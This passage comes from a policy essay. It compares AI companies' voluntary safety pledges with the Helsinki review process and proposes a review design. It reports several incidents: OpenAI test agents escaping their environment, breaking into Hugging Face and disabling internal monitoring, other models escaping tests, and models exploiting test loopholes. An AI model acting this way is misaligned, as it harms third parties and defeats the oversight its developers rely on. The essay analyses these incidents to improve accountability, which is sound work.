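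1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. In this respect the accord responded to experience, although it came from a single meeting with the president, not from a review of earlier promises.

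All six companies had signed the Seoul Commitments. But the accord's four layers concern how a company supervises its models, and none includes the central Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A company could therefore pass a review under the accord without explaining why it had weakened its pledge to pause.

The accord initially had no deadlines. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, describing the agreement as a start. When introducing the agreement, Trump told reporters that the models were very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, even though the agreement relies on outside auditors.

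The administration then assigned the follow-up to its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The adoption started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not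 tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's four goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. According to Stan, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

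This is more follow-up than any AI summit has arranged, and Paris suggests that most of the companies will have produced something by each date. But a company can meet the December deadlines by appointing people, signing a contract and publishing a plan. The January standards might restrict its conduct more, but the company writes them itself.

The timing of the audits is also a problem. The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee that meets in January will probably have little or no independent evidence, and will have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff report.

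Unlike a review conference, the committee meetings will also have each company's directors review only their own company. Rival companies, foreign governments and outside researchers will not be there to question it, and the published deadlines don't require the committee to make its findings public. Independent directors may well ask hard questions, particularly if they fear lawsuits, but they also have a duty to shareholders, who could lose a great deal if a model is delayed.

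LaCasse reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The companies may still fear a penalty, because the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June. So even if all six meet the deadlines, we would learn little about whether review works without penalties.

### The Paris Call

President Macron's Paris Call of 9 November is unusual because governments and companies signed the same text. Press accounts differ on the number of signatories, but the official list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The US Treasury secretary joined the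 discussion, according to Stanciuc, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The French presidency's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul Commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for co-operation. The Seoul promises are thus still being cited two and a half years after the companies made them. But the signatories did not discuss in the text how far anyone had kept those promises. Mistral signed it even though its Seoul framework had still been missing in July. At a review conference, another signatory could have raised this before welcoming Mistral to a new agreement.

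Some of the new promises would be fairly easy to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and an inspector could ask to see these work.

Other promises are more open to dispute. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices and arrangements. The last condition would let a company refuse an evaluator more access than it already gives. On serious incidents, the signatories recognised the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which commits them to very little.

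The Paris Call sets no date for a review and names no body to carry one out. It mentions the international network of government AI institutes, which could help make test results easier to compare. The network's members already know how to evaluate models, so they might be able to supply evidence for a review. But the signatories did not ask the network to judge whether companies have kept their promises, which is a different task from testing models.

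### Dumfries House and Manchester

The Dumfries House Principles contain even less that could be reviewed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted them after King Charles invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. Negotiations took about two months and included what the king called robust debate. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

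According to LaCasse, the ten principles include building models that are safe, honest and transparent, keeping humans in control, protecting the environment and respecting human dignity. In early December it was still unclear how binding the principles were meant to be. A reviewer could probably tell whether a company had published a safety report, but would have trouble proving that it had not been prudent enough.

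By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed three new agreements in just over two months, in addition to the Seoul Commitments. The agreements overlap, but each has different signatories and wording. This makes it harder to hold either company to account, because a critic first has to choose which text to cite, and the company may prefer to discuss another.

Britain is planning a further agreement. In September Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said it would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to broker a global deal on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described Britain as a possible "honest broker" because of its ties with the European Union, the United States and China. At the end of November his office named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks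 and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 has some advantages over the summit series. Its leaders meet every year whatever happens to AI policy, and both the United States and China are members. But AI companies are not members, so they would need to sign separately or wait for their governments to pass on the obligations. The G20 also has a new president each year and no permanent secretariat, so unless the compact includes its own review date, the government that takes over in 2028 could move on to another subject.

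Nobody has signed the Manchester Compact yet, so it is the only agreement here whose drafters can still add a review clause before asking for signatures. Such a clause would suit the subjects Burnham's office has chosen, disclosure and independent checks, because both produce material that delegates could examine.

### What happens outside the documents

Participants may have raised broken promises at the summits even though no findings were published. Many governments have to accept a final statement, so drafters tend to remove criticism. The concluding document from Belgrade was almost empty too, but Arthur Goldberg's criticism there became public. There is no comparable record of a government using an AI summit to question a named company about its Seoul promises.

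Officials may well have put pressure on companies in private. The organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for the Oxford Martin memo, and Velasco and colleagues write that the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, because an employee who wants more time for testing has a better argument if the chief executive is about to appear beside a prime minister. But the organisers have an interest in believing that the summits worked, and the memo was written to argue for continuing them.

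Private influence can also fail without anyone outside noticing. The day after the White House accord, Duball described a *New York Times* report, based on OpenAI's internal emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored them. OpenAI had signed the Seoul Commitments, published a safety framework and answered the OECD's questionnaire. Anyone who reviewed only those documents would have missed the employees' warnings.

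## Where the Helsinki design fits AI developers and where it fails

The Swiss government could copy much of the Helsinki procedure for the Geneva summit in 2027. It could schedule several days of review before any new proposals and keep the meeting open until participants agreed on the date of the next one. But the Helsinki states judged one another by a fixed text, could see many breaches from abroad, and thought they could wait two or three years between meetings. AI companies differ on all three points, and organisers can make up for only some of the differences.

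### Who would judge the companies

The Helsinki states reviewed one another, so an American delegate who brought up Soviet prisons had to expect questions about unemployment at home. AI companies have no such forum, so either governments or rival companies would have to question them.

Of the possible reviewers, rival developers know the most. An engineer at Google could tell much sooner than a diplomat whether OpenAI's description of a safety test made sense. However, competition law in the United States and Europe generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output, and even sharing release plans can be illegal. Rivals also have reasons to exaggerate one another's faults, or to keep quiet about a fault they share.

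Governments could therefore run the review and let rivals submit written questions about published documents. The rivals would not see confidential evidence or discuss when to release a model. Velasco and colleagues suggested that companies could attend the summit series as observers if only countries could be members. For a review, this would improve on Helsinki, where the Soviet delegation kept human rights out of the Belgrade document. As an observer, OpenAI would have no veto and could not block a finding that only governments had to adopt.

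If the meeting worked by consensus, a company's home government could still block a finding. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and both governments see them as important to national power. Terman and Voeten's work on UN reviews suggests that friendly governments are less likely to criticise but have more influence when they do. The organisers could copy "consensus minus one" to stop the home government from blocking a finding, but they could not make it examine companies it wanted to protect. Given its refusal to sign in Paris, the United States might stay away from a meeting with that rule.

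### What governments could trade

Western governments got new human-rights promises in Madrid partly because the Soviet Union wanted a security conference. AI companies want things from governments too, such as public contracts, electricity connections for data centres, and export licences. A group of governments could agree to buy advanced AI only from companies that attend the review and answer questions.

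Linkage of this kind is close to enforcement, because a government that cancels a contract over a broken safety promise is in effect penalizing the company. Making the contract conditional only on attending the reviews and answering questions fully would keep linkage separate from enforcement, but would give the company less reason to keep its promise.

Companies also want restraint from one another, as the leading developers' conditional support for a pause shows. At a review, each could tell the governments in confidence what it would need from the others, and the governments could then propose terms. Competition law makes it hard for the companies to negotiate those terms themselves.

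A trade works only while the governments can withhold their side of it without serious harm to themselves. Western governments could do without a security conference for years. A government is in a weaker position if it relies on a company's models for cyber-defence or fears losing the industry to another country, and this weakness will probably grow as the models become more useful.

### A text that companies can rewrite

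No government could change the Final Act alone, but each AI company writes and revises its own safety framework. The organisers could fix this fairly easily by having each company deposit the framework in force on the day a meeting closes. The next meeting would judge the company's conduct by that version. The company could still change its policy between meetings. A stricter rule would apply at once, but if the company weakened a rule, it would have to explain the change, and the reviewers would report on its conduct under both versions.

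If the companies had done this in Paris in February 2025, delegates in New Delhi a year later would have judged Anthropic by a text that still contained its promise to pause. Anthropic might have dropped the promise anyway, but it would have had to defend the decision to governments in a public meeting. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies also state the maximum risk they will accept, so that any later weakening is easy to see.

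People can still disagree about what a text means after it is frozen. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses it only if the company observes or expects its AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power. Around the start of November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the same policy alongside a new METR report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

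Both readings may be made in good faith. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. An estimate that uncertain can't show whether a company has passed a threshold of twice its historical rate. A company could reduce such disputes by stating in advance what evidence would count and which outside panel would interpret it. But it could still reject the panel's conclusion, and the measurement would be no more precise.

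### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

Western organisations could count Soviet emigrants, and the families of political prisoners knew who was in prison, but an AI company can switch off a safeguard without anyone outside noticing. It may also break a promise without knowing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore release a model above its own danger threshold because the model had looked harmless in testing.

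Giving an outside evaluator access to the company helps, but delegates may still learn little. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal evidence and kept the right to redact it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

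Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since the report dealt with how Anthropic was using AI to do research faster. But it also means that companies may often have the most reason to hide the evidence that would be most useful to a review.

The organisers could divide the evidence into a public file and a closed one. A few technically trained officials, bound to secrecy, would read the closed file and tell the delegates whether the public summary was fair. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 similarly let foreign inspectors watch an army exercise without its plans being published. But much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to piece it together, so less experienced officials would probably do no better.

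### Dissidents and employees

At AI companies, the closest counterparts to the Helsinki monitors are employees and independent evaluators. Employees know far more about their company than the Moscow monitors knew about the KGB, and they risk their careers, whereas the monitors risked years in a labour camp. Some have already spoken out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former staff who saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

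The Seoul Commitments contain nothing like the Final Act's clause on people's right to know and act upon their rights. In a new text, companies could promise to let employees send safety evidence to the review's staff, and not to punish them or use confidentiality agreements against them. This promise would also lack legal force, and a manager who wanted to get rid of an employee for sending evidence could usually find another reason. Many employees also own shares in the company, so unlike the dissidents they could lose money if their warnings are believed.

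Evaluators need the company's permission to return, so they have a reason to be lenient. The review's staff could copy the Gujarat remedy by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund. But very few organisations can currently do this work, so a company might face the same evaluator every time even if the staff chose at random.

### How much AI changes between meetings

Soviet prisons changed little between the Belgrade and Madrid meetings. We can estimate how much AI would change in the same amount of time using a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. That time indicates how hard the task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

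Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI models' time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The last two figures describe the trend since late 2024, at 80 per cent reliability.

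The number of doublings between two meetings is the number of months between them divided by the doubling time. The 32 months between Belgrade and Madrid, for example, contain 32/4.2 = 7.6 doublings, which is growth by a factor of a little under 200 (2^7.6).

| Interval | Months | Doublings, if one takes 8 months | 4.7 months | 4.2 months | Growth in task length at 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
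| Yearly summit | 12 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 7 times |
| Final Act to Belgrade | 26 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 73 times |
| Belgrade to Madrid | 32 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 | about 200 times |
| Madrid to Vienna | 38 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 | about 530 times |

Suppose that when the Belgrade meeting closed, the best AI models could do tasks that take a person one hour. By the time the Madrid meeting opened, they would be able to do tasks that take a person five weeks of full-time work. Delegates would be reviewing promises about systems that hardly anyone still used. With yearly meetings, the models would go from one-hour tasks to seven-hour tasks between meetings, which is still a large change for a safety policy to cover.

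The pace may have increased since then. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after its February estimate, were well above the trend. If the doubling time fell by half, to 2.1 months, a single year would contain nearly six doublings, almost as many as the table gives for the 26 months before Belgrade. The faster research that METR estimates at Anthropic could shorten the doubling time this much, but research speed and doubling time are too different to convert one into the other.

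These figures are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, which would put the number of doublings in a year between 2.6 and 3.2. But the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two.

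Doublings also vary in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tests are also running out of tasks long enough to measure the top of the scale. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on the task collection it was using in May 2026, and the longest task in AISI's collection takes 12 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

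The most serious objection is that benchmark results may not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the number of doublings, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the table overstates how quickly useful abilities grow. A reviewer concerned with hacking may still care more about the benchmarks, because many benchmark tasks are things an attacker would want done.

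The organisers would have to meet every four or five months to keep the change between meetings to about one doubling. That pace is practical for officials, since the money-laundering task force already updates its grey list about as often. In the earlier model, four months is also the longest safe interval for the firm in the closer race, if each review has an even chance of exposing a breach.

### A workable design

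A review could have a small core staff and hold one political meeting and two shorter technical ones each year, spaced four months apart, much as Velasco and colleagues proposed for the summits. They also credited part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope, so the review should cover only the most advanced models and leave jobs, culture and economic growth to other parts of the summit.

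The six main rules would be:

1. **A frozen baseline.** Delegates judge each company by the Seoul Commitments and by the framework it deposited when the last meeting closed.
2. **A common reporting form.** Every company answers the same questions, with numbers where possible. For example, how often did an AI agent act outside its test environment? For how many days was a promised safeguard switched off? The OECD could adapt its existing questionnaire.
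3. **An outside evidence file.** Evaluators, employees and anyone harmed by a model can submit evidence. The staff check it and give the company two weeks to reply, then publish both sides with a list of redactions.
4. **The right to name cases.** Any government taking part can raise a particular event at a particular company without the consent of the others. The record includes the company's answer or its refusal to give one.
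5. **A fixed next date.** The participants set the date of the next meeting before they close the current one. If they can't agree, it takes place four months later by default, so nobody can end the series by withholding consent.
6. **Special sessions.** Three governments together, or an organisation that a model has harmed, can call one. The company has ten days to answer in writing, and the session opens within 30 days of the request.

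The ten days come from the Moscow Mechanism. The default date removes a veto that nearly ended the series of follow-up meetings in Madrid. Small problems would go on the reporting form, because a special session for each would soon exhaust the delegates.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect companies to accept the reporting form and resist the rules that could embarrass them. That seems likely, but the organisers would not need the companies' consent for everything. Researchers can already collect evidence, a government can name a case at any time, and anyone can freeze the baseline by saving a copy of each framework on the right day. The companies' co-operation matters most for the closed evidence and for the special sessions, which would have little to discuss if the company stayed away.

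### The break-in at Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and exposed five customer datasets.

The table shows when information about it came out. Its sources are the complaint, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

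| Date in 2026 | What became known |
|---|---|
| July, days after the attack | OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, by its own account |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI reported that the agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure |
| September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation and sent a subpoena on the 30th |
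| Early October | OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring |
| 16 November | Bonta sued, stating that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed 27 |

A yearly review held in February, when the New Delhi summit took place, would have come five months before the break-in. Delegates could have asked whether OpenAI's test environments were secure. OpenAI would probably have said yes, since Bonta alleges that it was already telling the public that it tested its models under strict control. The delegates might have known to doubt this answer only if the employees who had raised concerns internally had also submitted them to the evidence file. The *New York Times* reported that the employees raised these concerns months before the break-in, which may still have been too late for a February review.

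The next yearly meeting would have been in February 2027, about seven months after OpenAI's announcement. By then, delegates would have had plenty of evidence, much of it from the lawsuit. But at the rates in the earlier table, they would have been discussing models about one and a half doublings behind the newest ones.

Hugging Face could have called a special session as soon as it discovered the attack. If the deadlines had run from the public announcement on 21 July, OpenAI's written answers would have been due by the end of the month. The session would have opened by 20 August, six days before OpenAI published its report and before California announced an investigation. The timing could have mattered, because engineers usually speak more freely before their company's lawyers start preparing for a case.

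The delegates could also have put the same questions to every other developer. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, complained that the lawsuit singled out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If so, the delegates had good reason to ask each lab how often it had lost control of its agents. A review could do this in an afternoon, whereas a lawsuit against one company does not question the others. The delegates could then have asked all the companies to suspend similar tests until an independent party had checked their test environments.

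California Attorney General Bonta alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegations are even roughly right, delegates at a review conference, who could only ask for information, would probably not have learned more than the state did with legal orders. The state's investigators also got OpenAI to admit to more than 80 incidents.

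The delegates would also have had trouble saying which promise OpenAI had broken. The Seoul Commitments deal mainly with severe risks from developing and releasing a model, and these agents were running on experimental models in a test. A special session might have been most useful for fixing that gap. It could have added a clause requiring companies to contain a model under test as securely as if it had no safeguards, since testers often remove them.

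No meeting could have shortened the attack, because OpenAI did not know it was happening and it ended long before delegates could have gathered. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new global bodies, treats emergency response as a separate function from building political agreement, which is what a review conference does. An emergency body would need staff on call and the authority to have a model shut down within hours. Special sessions can only help with what follows the attack, including any repeat at another company.

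### The laws behind the frameworks

California and the European Union have already given company frameworks some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows fines when a company breaks its own framework and also covers models that companies use only internally. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose a risk to society as a whole. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026.

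The title page of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, not Senate Bill 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public, failed to follow its own internal policies and misled people about its safeguards. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

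The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be only $400,000. Counting every misled customer would produce a far higher figure, but OpenAI would probably worry more about the orders to change its practices.

The case shows how a promise can have legal consequences even if nobody can sue to enforce it. Bonta is not asking the court to enforce the Seoul Commitments. But a state may be able to sue a company for deception if it knowingly makes a false public claim that it tests its models safely. A company's statements to a review conference could become evidence in such a case. Soviet diplomats had no comparable reason to be careful when they described their country's record in Belgrade.

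This could make reviews more honest, because a false answer would be riskier, but it could also make them less informative. A company that expects to be fined or sued for admissions like Anthropic's about its bioweapon filters will write shorter reports. US aviation regulators address a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Legislators could protect voluntary reports of AI incidents in the same way, while still penalizing companies that conceal them.

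Law can supply some of what the design lacks. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and a statute can protect employees who report dangers, as Senate Bill 53 does to some extent. Reviews could also help fill gaps in the law. For example, successive reviews could build a public record of how companies, evaluators and governments interpret the same clauses, which would help settle what counts as a violation under Senate Bill 53. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, which was quick for a case of this size, but a judgment could take years, and by then several generations of models will have replaced the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

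So far, there is no good example of review alone, without law, getting an AI company to give up something valuable or reveal something it was determined to hide. Even the companies that met the Paris deadline could see that regulation was coming.

For some developers, however, there may be little law to rely on. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make them legal requirements. A Californian court would find it very hard to get internal documents from Zhipu in Beijing. Delegates in Geneva could give Zhipu and OpenAI the same form and ask them the same questions, if the Chinese government let Zhipu attend.
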